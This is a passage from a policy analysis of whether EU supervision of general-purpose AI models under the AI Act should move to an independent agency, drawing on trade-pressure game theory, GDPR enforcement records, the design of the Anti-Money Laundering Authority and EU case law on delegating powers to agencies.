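Bruegel's result depends on the US giving up once it sees that the agency will not yield. But if Trump had promised tariffs so publicly that he could not back down either, both sides would carry on and the result would be −2 for the EU and −6 for the US. The EU would have done better to give up. Bruegel argues that the US could not hold out for long, because this is its worst outcome. That may be true over several years, but European exporters would pay the tariffs in the meantime.

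A president may also not care about the 4 points his country loses from tariffs. If tariffs win him votes, he might impose them whatever the EU does. In that case the EU should enforce, because −2 is better than −5. Yielding therefore makes sense only if the opponent is tough enough to carry out a threat and reliable enough to drop it once the EU yields. Trump's record on reliability is poor. After the 2025 trade deal he threatened to take over Greenland, which nearly ended the deal, and threatened tariffs on France and Spain.

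Trade threats aimed at the institutions that can change the law are a more serious problem for Bruegel's argument. An independent agency could not drop a case for political reasons, but the Commission could still propose a weaker law, and Parliament and the Council could pass it. In November 2025 the US was already asking for changes to digital rules in return for lower steel tariffs.

Changing a law is harder than delaying a case, however. It requires public votes in both institutions, takes months, and weakens the rules for every company instead of sparing one. In the example, suppose the EU would lose 4 points by changing the law. Even if it were certain of tariffs, it would rather enforce the law and get −2 than change it and get −4. If it would lose only 1 point by changing the law, it would give in. An agency therefore helps most when the law it enforces has strong political support.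 It would help less with the AI Act while lawmakers are still amending it, since they could add a concession to Washington to an amendment they plan to pass anyway.

The US can also put pressure on individuals, including those who cannot decide cases. Most of the people it barred from entry in December 2025 held no public office. The head of an independent agency might fear losing access to the US as much as a commissioner would, and could have fewer political allies.

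Bruegel gives the example of Ofcom, the independent regulator that enforces the UK's Online Safety Act. In January 2026 Ofcom began investigating the social network X, and the US State Department threatened the UK with retaliation. Bruegel considers the threat empty because the British government does not control Ofcom's investigations. Ofcom's independence did not prevent the threat. It is harder to tell from one case whether independence makes such threats fail, because the British Parliament can still amend the Act.

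The game also wrongly assumes that every case deserves enforcement. If the evidence against a company is weak, the EU gains nothing by fining it, and a body that always enforces would make things worse. The agency must be free to drop a weak case even when politicians want a fine.

### Do independent regulators decide better?

Some of the research Bruegel reviews shows that political influence distorts decisions. Lambert (2019) found that American bank regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied them. Mehta and colleagues (2020) found that mergers received more favourable reviews if the companies came from the districts of powerful members of Congress who oversaw the antitrust authorities.

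These findings support the worry about political influence, but they also complicate the case for an agency, because several of the American authorities involved are formally independent, including the Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission. Companies can lobby an agency directly, and the parliament that holds it to account can also put pressure on it.

Koop and Hanretty's study, which linked the formal independence of 30 competition authorities to a better reputation, is the most direct evidence for independence. It also found that larger authorities had better ratings. Guidi (2015), who studied competition policy in the EU, confirmed Ma's finding that independence on paper is not enough. Koop and Jordana (2022) surveyed research on energy, telecoms and financial regulators and found that studies tended to report either a positive effect or no significant effect.

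It is reasonable to conclude that independence usually does no harm and often helps, but there are several reasons for caution in applying this to AI:

- Koop and Hanretty measured reputation. Experts may rate an independent authority more highly partly because they approve of independence.
- Countries with honest and capable governments may be more likely both to create independent authorities and to enforce the law well. In that case independence would not be the cause of better enforcement.
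- The studies mostly compare authorities that are more or less independent of their own governments, whereas the worry about the Commission is that it also runs trade policy.
- None of these findings directly tests whether a regulator can resist a foreign government that threatens tariffs.

The finding about independence on paper probably applies best to an AI agency, because it concerns how governments keep control of any authority. If the Commission could dismiss the agency's head or cut its budget after an unwelcome case, the agency would resemble the authorities for which Ma found no effect. An agency that started with half of the AI Office's staff could also lose as much from understaffing as it gained from independence.

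### Has pressure affected a decision under the AI Act?

No AI Act decision has yet shown signs of trade pressure, but there have been few opportunities for it. By early December 2026 the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against any GPAI provider. Bruegel, which thinks AI supervision should stay in the Commission for now, noted in March that there was also no evidence of incorrect enforcement under the DMA or the DSA. Reports about the Google fine have since strengthened the suspicion of delay, but they don't concern the AI Act.

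The US put pressure on the rules themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 MEPs who had helped write the Act worried that lobbying by American companies and pressure from the Trump administration would lead the Commission to water down its code of practice for GPAI providers. *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in July Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy director, complained that American companies had to sign the code for access to the European market. The Commission published the code anyway, and most leading American providers signed it. It is hard to know whether the code would have been stricter without the pressure.

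Washington may also object less to supervision of AI safety than to the DMA. Axios (2026) reports that by September 2026 the Trump administration had its own voluntary system for reviewing some advanced models before release, with government access for up to 30 days. In Bruegel's game, *L* could be smaller for an EU request to fix a dangerous model than for an order to redesign Google Search. This reasoning would not extend to a fine of several billion euros or a ban on an American model.

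The first requests also carry a risk of the opposite error. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that Virkkunen commented on the companies in October, while the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were still open. She said that companies' warnings about dangerous AI could be part of their marketing, and that a company which called its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Such remarks are understandable from a politician, but if the Commission later fines either company, the company's lawyers could argue that she had already made up her mind. The head of an independent agency would have less reason to comment on an open case.

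The Commission's treatment of the AI-generated summaries in Google Search is an early sign of how it handles a contested question about AI. According to Handelsblatt's sources, the Commission regarded the summaries as another way for Google to favour its own services, but its July decision did not order Google to change them. The Commission said that Google could apply the decision's principles to the summaries and that talks would continue, according to Khaleej Times' *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine* (2026). The Commission may have held back out of sensible caution about a new product or as a concession to avoid a larger dispute.

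## Uneven national enforcement of EU data protection law

Supporters of an independent AI Office also expect it to enforce the law more consistently. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the EU since May 2018, is a useful test of that expectation. The national authorities that enforce it may not take instructions from any government, yet they differ widely in how often they fine companies, how fast they work and how they interpret the same rules.

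### How the GDPR divides the work

Each member state has at least one data protection authority, and Germany has several because its federal states have their own. The authorities handle complaints, investigate organisations, order changes and impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. The EU's top court requires them to have "complete independence", a stricter standard than the one for the authorities that check AI systems under the AI Act, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Looming Enforcement Crisis in European Digital Policy* (2025).

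A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main European establishment. This arrangement is called the one-stop-shop, and that country's authority is the lead authority. For Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and Microsoft it is Ireland's. A cross-border case goes through these steps:

1. Someone complains to any authority, or an authority opens a case itself. The lead authority investigates.
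2. The lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can raise "relevant and reasoned objections".
3. If the lead authority rejects the objections, the case goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor. It makes a binding decision by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if the first attempt fails, according to The National Law Review.
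4. The lead authority adopts the final decision on that basis.

In urgent cases any authority can act on its own territory for up to three months and then ask the Board to order final measures.

The Board settled no disputes in 2024 or 2025, which the EDPB (2026) regards as a sign of growing consensus. The authorities issued 572 final one-stop-shop decisions in 2025, so the absence of disputes was not due to a lack of cases. But they may still disagree on some decisions, since an authority may let a decision it dislikes pass to avoid a long dispute.

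Another disagreement reached the Board in 2026, over a complaint by noyb, a digital rights group in Vienna, about the cookie banner of VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster. The Belgian authority wanted to dismiss the complaint as an abuse because noyb had found someone to complain as part of a mass campaign. On 28 May the Board told it to examine the merits (EDPB, 2026). The Belgian authority welcomed the legal certainty, but lawyers quoted in Law Society of Ireland's *McCann FitzGerald warns on EDPB ruling* (2026) fear that activists will now file complaints on an industrial scale. The Austrian authority had passed the complaint to Belgium in 2023, so it took about three years to decide only that the merits had to be examined.

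### What fine counts measure

Zenner and Koomen use the number of fines as their main evidence of uneven enforcement. In 2024 the German authorities issued 416 fines, the Spanish authority 281 and the Italian one 140, while they write that "a dozen member states" issued fewer than ten. The figures come from the EDPB's annual report (2025). The dozen includes Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which apply the GDPR but are not in the EU, so the correct number is nine. The number of member states with fewer than ten fines rose to 13 in 2025.

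| Country | Fines in 2024 | Total in 2024 | Fines in 2025 | Total in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 416 | €13.8 million | 499 | €48.1 million |
| Spain | 281 | €35.6 million | 324 | €45.2 million |
| Italy | 140 | €145.3 million | 190 | €15.0 million |
| France | 87 | €55.2 million | 84 | €486.9 million |
| Slovakia | 38 | €0.09 million | 542 | €0.47 million |
| Ireland | 7 | €652.0 million | 4 | €530.8 million |
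| Sweden | 6 | €5.3 million | 3 | €0.02 million |

The ranking depends heavily on whether one counts the number of fines or their total value. Slovakia issued the most fines in 2025, but they averaged less than €900. Ireland's four fines made up nearly half of the roughly €1.15 billion that all the authorities imposed. A single case can also dominate a country's total. Italy's 2024 total includes a €79.1 million fine against the energy company Enel Energia, according to DSGVO-Portal's *Review GDPR fines and data breaches 2024*.

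Some of the differences have explanations other than weak enforcement. Estonia issued nine fines in 2024, which is more per inhabitant than Germany. Denmark's authority cannot impose fines, so it reports serious breaches to the police, and a court decides. Data sets also disagree. apd.cat's *More than 7,144 million in GDPR fines* (2026) ranks Spain first and Germany only fourth since 2018, perhaps because authorities do not publish every fine.

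Sweden issued six fines in a year when Spain issued 281. Sweden has more than ten million people, so population does not explain the gap. Differences in budgets, priorities and legal traditions probably do, and the number of complaints people make may too.

Fine counts also leave out other enforcement actions. In the TikTok case that produced most of Ireland's 2025 total, the authority also ordered the company to stop sending European users' data to China unless it complied with the law, and that order may cost TikTok more than the €530 million fine. The table omits reprimands, warnings and settlements as well. Fine counts also do not show whether companies obey the law, since a country with few fines may have careful companies or a passive authority.

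Still, fines matter for deterrence. In a noyb survey reported in its *Data Protection Day*, 67.4% of data protection professionals said that a fine against their own company would push its managers towards compliance. Noyb also calculates that only 1.3% of cases before the authorities end in a fine. It campaigns for tougher enforcement, but a low rate everywhere would be a bigger problem than the gap between Germany and Sweden.

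### The dispute over Ireland

Ireland has issued only seven fines, but its Data Protection Commission leads most cases against the largest American platforms, so any delay there holds up enforcement against them across the EU.

The best-known criticism of the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) is that it dismisses 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision. Zenner and Koomen repeated this in September 2026 as a current figure, but it comes from noyb's *Irish DPC "handles" 99,93% of GDPR complaints, without decision?* (2021). The DPC had received more than 10,000 complaints in 2020 and planned six or seven formal decisions for 2021, and noyb derived the percentage from those two numbers. noyb (2023) later counted 19,581 complaints and 37 formal decisions over five years, only eight of them based on a complaint. Most of the complaints came from within Ireland, and many people who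 complain about a local firm want their data corrected and do not need a formal ruling.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties found in 2023 that other data protection authorities had overruled three-quarters of the Irish authority's decisions in cross-border EU cases, usually to demand tougher action (The Irish Times, *Three quarters of Irish data watchdog's data privacy decisions since 2018 overruled*, 2023). It also found that the Irish authority had closed 83% of cross-border complaints by "amicable resolution". The Irish authority sued the European Data Protection Board, arguing that the Board had exceeded its powers in three binding decisions on Meta's services, and lost in the EU's General Court in January 2025.

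The authority can reasonably answer several of these criticisms. Helen Dixon, then its head, told the Irish parliament in 2021 that the law did not oblige it to issue a decision on every complaint, and that some of its critics had opposed the one-stop-shop from the start. The authority has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since May 2018, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In 2025 it concluded 208 cross-border complaints, 43% more than the year before, and the other authorities accepted its TikTok decision without a dispute.

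Des Hogan, the current chair of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, blames the companies' lawyers for part of the delay. He told an Irish parliamentary committee that large platforms were challenging all but two of the commission's fines against them, according to the Irish Examiner's *Commission facing Big Tech's 'very well-resourced legal teams' in data protection cases*. Ireland has therefore not collected most of the €4.04 billion. An AI supervisor should expect similar legal challenges, whoever employs its staff.

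Resources also explain some of the record. The Irish authority had 295 staff at the end of 2025, about twice as many as the AI Office, and received 16,160 new cases that year. The government that hosts the big technology companies also sets the authority's budget, and so decides how many people investigate them. The authority asked it to raise that budget by about €10 million to €39.8 million, partly to counter an "unfair narrative" that it was soft on those companies, as The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025) reported.

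It also appoints the commissioners. In October 2025 Niamh Sweeney, who had worked for Meta, began a five-year term. Max Schrems, noyb's co-founder, called it "mind-blowing" that a former Meta lobbyist had joined the authority, according to IAPP's *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment* (2026).

This record does not prove that the Irish government has influenced a case. Zenner and Koomen argue that member states are tempted to shield their industries even where the law requires independence, and Ireland has an obvious motive. But lack of money, constant litigation and a cautious reading of the law could have produced the same record.

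### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's authority has the opposite reputation. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, objecting that the company had not told people how it used their data, had no valid legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of data for training, and an age check.

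Italy could act alone because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU until February 2024. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statistical report on OSS cross-border complaints* (2022) explains that only companies based in the EU qualify for the one-stop-shop. OpenAI therefore had no lead authority, and each national authority could have reached its own conclusion about the same product.

The Board responded in April 2023 by setting up a ChatGPT taskforce. The authorities wrote a common questionnaire for OpenAI and compared their findings on accuracy, transparency, fairness and people's rights over their data. The taskforce could not decide a case or overrule Italy. In 2025 the Board extended the taskforce's work to generative AI in general, mainly for companies without a European establishment.

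The order led to real changes within a month, some of which reached users outside Italy. A European procedure would very likely have taken longer. But a company that has to satisfy 27 authorities in turn may face 27 sets of demands, and Italians lost a service that remained available in France. In December 2024 the Italian authority also fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company said it would appeal.

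The AI Act would not prevent a similar order today. It makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of GPAI models, but only for the Act's own rules. Data protection authorities still decide whether a company may train a model on personal data. In April 2025, for example, the Irish authority opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' data to train generative AI models. Moving the AI Office out of the Commission would not change this. A model provider would still answer to the Office for systemic risk and to national authorities for personal data, and the two could disagree about the same training data.

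### Deadlines from 2027

The EU has tried to reduce the differences in speed. Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 sets common procedures for cross-border GDPR cases and will apply from 2 April 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025). Digital Watch's *New EU rules aim to accelerate GDPR complaint handling* reports that simple cases must finish within 12 months and standard investigations within 15, with up to 12 more months for particularly complex ones. The regulation also sets common criteria for deciding which complaints are admissible, according to Pingen's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints* (2026).

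The new deadlines are short by past standards. Ireland's TikTok inquiry lasted about 43 months, from September 2021 to April 2025, while the new maximum is 27 months. But an authority could meet the deadline by investigating less thoroughly, and the regulation does not provide the staff to do the same work faster. Authorities can also still differ on how large a fine should be.

The European Parliament's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2025) records the Swedish parliament's objection that the regulation setting time limits on GDPR investigations went further than necessary. The EU adopted it anyway, seven and a half years after the GDPR began to apply. The AI Act sets no comparable time limit on the Commission's investigations of model providers, and lawmakers could add one without creating an agency.

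### Independence and consistency

Independence protects the 27 national authorities from orders, but it does not make them agree. It can even make agreement harder, since only a formal dispute can make the Belgian authority follow the Austrian one. Where the GDPR has produced consistent results, it has done so through the European Data Protection Board's binding decisions and the other authorities' right to object.

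Enforcement of the rules for AI systems could be uneven too, because national authorities do most of the work. The AI Act's board can only advise, so these authorities could diverge more over a hiring tool than they do over a social network under the GDPR. Binding dispute settlement, common deadlines and adequate budgets would help. So would supervising more systems at EU level, or letting an EU agency take over cases that a national authority has failed to pursue, as some reformers propose. The Commission could handle this EU-level work as consistently as an independent agency could.

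The concern that 27 authorities will enforce the law differently has little force for GPAI models, because these models have only one supervisor. Ireland's record points to a different danger. The one-stop-shop made the Irish authority close to a single supervisor for the largest platforms, but the other authorities corrected it when they thought it too lenient. Nobody has that role for GPAI models. If the AI Office closes a case against OpenAI on terms that are too lenient, national authorities can't object to the draft decision or take the matter to a vote.

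An EU-level agency would not depend on one host government for its budget and appointments, which removes one of the suspicions about Ireland's enforcement, but the Commission already has that advantage. An agency could still be consistently slow or lenient, so its founding law would need to give national authorities a right to object to its draft decisions, regardless of the law's rules on instructions from the Commission.

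## The Anti-Money Laundering Authority as a model, and the legal limits on EU agencies

The Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) is the newest EU agency with the power to supervise and fine companies directly, and proposals for a digital enforcer from Bruegel and from Zenner and Koomen borrow its design. AMLA's founding law protects the people who decide cases much better than the AI Act protects the head of the AI Office. But AMLA will not supervise any bank before 2028, so nobody yet knows how it will behave when a powerful company or government objects to a case. Lawmakers left some discretionary decisions to the Commission because EU case law restricts what an agency may decide, and an independent AI supervisor would face the same restriction.

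### How AMLA chooses the firms it supervises

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as lawful income. EU law requires banks and many other businesses to check their customers and report suspicious transactions. Member states applied these requirements through their own differing rules, which left gaps that criminals could exploit, according to International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026). The founding law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1620* (2024), therefore gives AMLA direct supervision of the riskiest financial firms. It sets out the selection step by step:

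1. Banks and other financial firms are candidates if they operate in at least six member states.
2. AMLA rates the risk that remains after a firm's own controls as low, medium, substantial or high, using data from national supervisors.
3. Firms with a high rating qualify. If there are too many, AMLA takes those active in the most member states. It breaks ties by choosing the firms with the largest share of transactions outside the EU.
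4. If a member state has no firm on the list, AMLA runs an extra selection there and adds a high-risk firm if it finds one.

AMLA plans to select 40 firms in the first round and can agree on a higher number with national supervisors if it has the staff. It will repeat the selection every three years.

A recital explains that "no discretion should be left to the Authority" over the list of banks it supervises. This keeps governments from bargaining over the list and makes it easier to defend in court. The AI Act's training-compute threshold works partly in the same way.

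### Joint teams and takeovers

A joint supervisory team will examine each selected firm. It consists of AMLA staff and officials from the national authorities that previously supervised the firm. An AMLA official coordinates the team, and the national members must follow the coordinator's instructions on the team's work, although they remain employed by their own authorities. The team reviews the firm's controls, coordinates inspections and helps to draft decisions, which it sends to AMLA's boards.

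This arrangement suits banks, which have branches and customers in many countries and deal with local prosecutors and tax rules. It would add less to the supervision of GPAI models, because a provider usually trains and tests a model in one place, often outside the EU. National officials would be more useful in cases about AI systems, where national law matters more.

National supervisors remain responsible for all other firms. AMLA periodically assesses how well they supervise, and it can settle disputes between financial supervisors with a binding decision if mediation fails. It can also take over the supervision of a firm in two ways.

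In the simpler case, the national supervisor asks for help, and AMLA normally has two months to assess the request. AMLA can agree only if the supervisor's measures have not worked, if the supervisor temporarily lacks capacity, or if several firms in a group are involved and the supervisors concerned want joint action.

The other way does not need the national supervisor's consent. Suppose AMLA has signs of serious breaches at a payment company that a national authority has ignored:

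1. AMLA asks the authority to investigate and to consider sanctions.
2. The authority must comply, and must report within 10 working days what it has done or plans to do.
3. If it does not, AMLA can ask the Commission for permission to take over the company.
4. The Commission has one month to decide and must justify its decision.
5. If it agrees, AMLA supervises the company for up to three years, with one possible extension of up to three more.

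AMLA cannot itself decide to take over supervision of a company against the national supervisor's wishes because, according to a recital, this "would require a discretionary decision". The Commission decides instead, so it could protect a company by refusing, though it would have to give reasons and inform Parliament and the Council.

A similar procedure could help with AI systems that national authorities fail to examine. For example, an agency could take over the case of a hiring tool if the responsible authority ignored strong evidence of discrimination. The procedure would be pointless for GPAI models, since national authorities do not supervise them.

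### Who decides, and what the Commission still controls

AMLA has two main boards. The general board brings together the national supervisors, with one vote per country, and adopts guidelines and draft technical standards. The heads of national financial intelligence units take the supervisors' place when the board deals with those units' work on suspicious transactions. The executive board consists of the chair and five full-time members, and decides cases against individual firms.

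The general board may give an opinion on a draft decision against a firm, and the executive board must explain in writing if it departs from that opinion. The supervisor from the firm's home country may join the executive board's discussion but must leave before the vote. Officials who investigate a breach may not take part in the executive board's deliberations. AMLA therefore uses national expertise without giving any government a vote on a fine.

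The Commission's representative on the Anti-Money Laundering Authority's general board has no vote and normally cannot attend discussions of individual firms. The Commission can vote on the executive board, but only on matters such as the budget and the work programme.

AMLA's chair and board members may not take instructions from any government or EU institution, and those bodies must respect their independence. They serve four-year terms, renewable once. The Council can remove them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. For 18 months after leaving, they may not work for a firm that AMLA supervises directly.

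The Commission keeps several ways to influence AMLA outside individual cases:

| Matter | The Commission's part |
|---|---|
| Cases against supervised firms | No vote |
| Appointment of the chair and board members | Draws up the shortlists and proposes the chair; Parliament approves and the Council appoints |
| Second term for the chair | Decides whether to propose it |
| Executive director, who runs the daily administration | Draws up the shortlist; the board can dismiss the director on the Commission's proposal |
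| Budget and work programme | One vote on the executive board |
| Fees and the procedure for fines | Adopts the detailed rules |
| Technical standards | Adopts them, and can amend them after consulting AMLA |

The possibility of a second term is the weakest point, because a chair who wants to stay has a reason to avoid annoying the Commission towards the end of the first four years. A single longer term would remove that incentive. The chair of the European Central Bank's supervisory board, for example, serves a non-renewable five-year term.

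The fees also protect AMLA less than they seem to. From 2028 they should provide about 70% of its revenue, according to Mondaq's *From Action To Acceleration*. The rest comes mainly from the EU budget. The selected firms, which AMLA supervises directly, will pay fees, and other financial firms active in at least six member states will pay at most a fifth of their rate. Parliament and the Council also approve AMLA's staffing plan each year, so they could limit the number of posts even if the fees would cover more.

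An AI supervisor would have far fewer companies to charge fees, and one large provider leaving the European market could noticeably reduce the supervisor's income. It would therefore probably need a contribution from the EU budget too.

### How far AMLA had got by late 2026

AMLA's founding law took effect on 26 June 2024, and Bruegel expects the agency to be fully operational about four years later. The whole process takes longer because the idea of an EU-wide agency dates from a 2021 proposal, according to Cyprus Mail's *Europe's anti-money laundering body set to be fully operational in 2028* (2026).

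| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Proposal for an EU agency |
| June 2024 | Founding law takes effect |
| July 2025 | AMLA begins operations |
| January 2026 | AMLA takes over related work from the European Banking Authority |
| By 1 July 2027 | Start of the first selection of firms |
| 10 July 2027 | New EU rules against money laundering take effect |
| 2028 | Direct supervision begins |

The encyclopedia article *Anti-Money Laundering Authority* gives the start dates for AMLA's operations and its takeover of the banking authority's work. AMLA may take six months to select the banks it will supervise, and supervision starts six months after it publishes the list. If AMLA uses all the time available, supervision will begin in mid-2028.

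In late 2026 AMLA was still preparing. It had hired 120 of its planned 432 staff by the end of 2025, on a budget of €13.6 million, and expects to spend €96 million in 2028. In May it published instructions for identifying firms that might qualify for the first selection (AMLA, 2026). National supervisors had until 15 August to collect the data, with corrections and a provisional list to follow, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *AMLA issues reporting package for the identification of provisionally eligible obliged entities* (2026). The Commission has until 1 January 2027 to adopt the detailed rules on fees and fines.

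An AI agency might not need the seven years AMLA is taking, because AMLA has to take over from many national authorities and wait for a new rulebook. Model supervision already has one set of rules, and an agency could start with officials from the AI Office. But 18 months after its founding law took effect, AMLA had fewer staff than the AI Office has now. If lawmakers created an AI agency, the Commission would need to keep supervising models until the agency was ready, and the Commission's best engineers might be looking for other jobs in the meantime.

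### ESMA and the European Central Bank

Since 2011, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, has directly supervised credit rating agencies, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. It has fined the European subsidiaries of Moody's and Fitch, two American-owned groups, a few million euros each. These fines show that an EU agency can punish American-owned companies, but they were too small to test whether it could withstand a tariff threat.

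ESMA's founding law gave decisions about individual firms to a board of national supervisors. Lawmakers chose a different arrangement for AMLA, reasoning in the recitals that such decisions need a smaller body than decisions about common rules. An AI agency should follow AMLA in this, to keep governments out of individual cases.

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises more than 100 of the largest banks in the euro area, and national authorities supervise the rest. Like AMLA, the ECB uses joint supervisory teams, but it can take over supervision of a smaller bank on its own initiative, without asking the Commission. It can also withdraw a bank's licence, whereas AMLA can only propose a withdrawal to the authority that granted the licence.

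The difference comes from the EU treaties, which make the ECB an EU institution and protect its independence. Article 127(6) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) also allows the Council, acting unanimously, to give the ECB tasks in supervising banks and other financial institutions, except insurers. The treaties have no equivalent article for AI. Lawmakers could give an AI agency teams like the ECB's, but only a treaty change ratified by every member state could give it the ECB's constitutional status.

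### What the Court allows an agency to decide

The Meroni doctrine takes its name from an Italian steel company. In the 1950s, the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, the Commission's predecessor, delegated the management of a scrap metal fund to two bodies governed by Belgian private law. Meroni objected to the payments the fund demanded, and in 1958 the Court of Justice ruled in the company's favour.

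One problem was that these bodies did not have to follow the same rules as the High Authority, such as giving reasons for decisions. The other was how much discretion they had. The Court accepted that an institution could delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court could review their use against objective criteria, but an institution could not delegate wide discretion, because that would transfer its policy choices, and responsibility for them, to someone else.

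Read strictly, this would prevent an EU agency from doing much more than calculations. But the EU has created dozens of agencies since then, and the Court had to decide whether the doctrine still applied to them. It gave its most important answer in January 2014, in case C-270/12. The case concerned a 2012 EU law that let ESMA, in an emergency, restrict short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The United Kingdom, then a member state, asked the Court to annul this power.

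The Court refused, because the law tightly limited ESMA's discretion:

- There had to be a threat to financial markets or financial stability that affected more than one country.
- National authorities must have failed to act, or their action must not have been enough.
- ESMA had to consider how well its measure would address the threat and whether the harm to markets would be out of proportion to the benefits.
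- It had to consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the whole financial system, and notify the national authorities.
- Each measure was temporary, and ESMA had to review it at least every three months.

An agency can therefore make difficult judgments if the law defines when it may act, what it must consider and how long a measure lasts, and if a court can check the result. The Court of Justice also rejected the UK's argument that the treaties allow lawmakers to give such powers only to the Commission or the Council. Bruegel concludes that the ruling "significantly relaxed" the Meroni doctrine.

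A judgment of 18 June 2024, in case C-551/22 P, suggests more caution. In 2017 the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, decided that the Spanish bank Banco Popular should be sold to its rival Santander for one euro. The law gave the Commission 24 hours to endorse the plan or object to its discretionary parts, and the Commission endorsed it. Investors who had lost their money sued the Board.

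The Court held that they had sued the wrong body, because the plan had no binding legal effect until the Commission endorsed it. It explained that lawmakers had given the Commission the final decision on the discretionary parts in order to respect Meroni.

On a narrow reading of this judgment, the Court only interpreted a law that already required the Commission's endorsement, and did not say that every agency needs one. On a broad reading, an agency can't take decisions with such large economic consequences alone, however well the law defines them. The narrow reading fits better with the 2014 judgment, which the Court did not overrule. But the broad reading is plausible enough that a company would probably use it against a new AI agency.

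Bruegel's legal analysis argues that the creation of AMLA confirmed that EU law allows agencies to have substantial powers, but it does not discuss the 2024 judgment. Zenner and Koomen make the same argument. AMLA's creation shows that Parliament, the Council and the Commission considered it lawful, but their view does not bind the Court. The EU's lawmakers signed AMLA's founding law on 31 May 2024, before the judgment, and published it the day after the judgment. AMLA has not yet fined a bank, so there has been no fine to challenge.

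### Article 114 as the legal basis

Every EU law also needs an article in the treaties that authorises it. For AMLA this was Article 114 TFEU, which lets the EU harmonise national rules to improve the internal market. Parliament and the Council adopt laws under Article 114 through the ordinary legislative procedure, so a qualified majority of governments is enough.

Harmonising national rules does not obviously include creating an agency. In 2006 the Court accepted Article 114 as the basis for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, because its work supported harmonised rules, but ENISA mainly gave advice. In the short-selling case, Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen advised the Court that ESMA's power to overrule inactive national authorities went beyond harmonisation. He recommended Article 352 instead, which requires unanimity in the Council. The Court disagreed and accepted Article 114, even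 for decisions that bind individual companies.

Zenner and Koomen call Article 114 "the most plausible available legal basis" for the agency they propose. The AI Act rests mainly on this article, and transferring the Commission's powers over model providers to an agency would amend the Act to change who implements its harmonised rules. These powers are also easier to transfer than the Commission's competition powers because they come from legislation and not directly from the treaties.

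The argument is still weaker for GPAI models than it was for AMLA. AMLA's recitals justify the agency as a way to reduce differences between national supervisors, but model providers already have a single supervisor. An opponent could argue that replacing one EU body with another does nothing for the internal market. Lawmakers could answer that companies and investors need enforcement that does not change with trade policy, but they would need evidence for this. An agency that also supervised AI systems, where national authorities do differ, would have a stronger legal basis than one limited to models.

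Zenner and Koomen also admit that a powerful agency with little Commission oversight "creates a constitutional tension" that their design reduces but does not remove, so they want treaty reform in the long term. If the Court accepted Jääskinen's view in a future case, a single government could veto the agency.

### Applying the test to the AI Act

The AI Act gives model supervision to the Commission, so lawmakers did not have to define every power narrowly enough for an agency to hold. Some powers could move to an agency almost unchanged, while others would need new criteria or a continuing role for the Commission.

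| Task | Mostly technical or a policy choice? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Designating models with systemic risk | Technical above the compute threshold, policy below it | AMLA's selection of firms |
| Requesting documents | Technical | ESMA and AMLA |
| Evaluating a model | Technical | AMLA's inspections |
| Judging whether risk reduction is adequate | Both | AMLA's reviews of banks' controls |
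| Ordering a withdrawal | Largely a policy choice | ESMA's short-selling bans, the Single Resolution Board |
| Fining | Technical if the law sets a formula | ESMA and AMLA |

#### Designation

An agency could easily apply the presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Even here it would have some discretion, because a provider can argue that its model does not pose such a risk.

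Designating a model below the threshold requires more judgment. Annex XIII of the Act lists criteria such as the model's size, the quality of its training data, its benchmark results and its number of users. Each is fairly objective, but the Act does not explain how to weigh them. Changing the threshold itself amounts to rule-making, and the Act has the Commission do it through a delegated act, which only the Commission can adopt under the treaties.

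Bruegel regards designation as one of the Commission's most discretionary powers, and Zenner and Koomen would leave it with the Commission. That is the safest choice legally, but it makes the agency less independent. If a government pressured the Commission into not designating a model, the agency could not enforce the stricter duties against its provider. Lawmakers could instead follow AMLA's example by having the Commission adopt a scoring method for models below the threshold and the agency apply it to each model.

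#### Documents and evaluations

The power to request documents is the easiest to transfer. The Act limits requests to information needed to check compliance, and courts can review the fines for refusing. AMLA's power will be wider, since it can also demand information from a bank's employees and contractors.

Evaluations require more expertise, which strengthens the case for an agency. In 2014 the Court treated the need for specialist knowledge as a good reason to give ESMA a task. The AI Act already limits the grounds for an evaluation. Choosing which model to test first also involves discretion, but supervisors ordinarily make such choices.

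#### Adequate risk reduction

Lawyers are most likely to disagree about this task. The Act does not define how much systemic risk may remain after a provider has tried to reduce it. Suppose tests show that a model's safeguards against helping someone make a biological weapon fail once in every 10,000 attempts. Measuring that rate is technical, but deciding whether it is low enough, given the model's benefits, is a choice about how much danger the public should accept.

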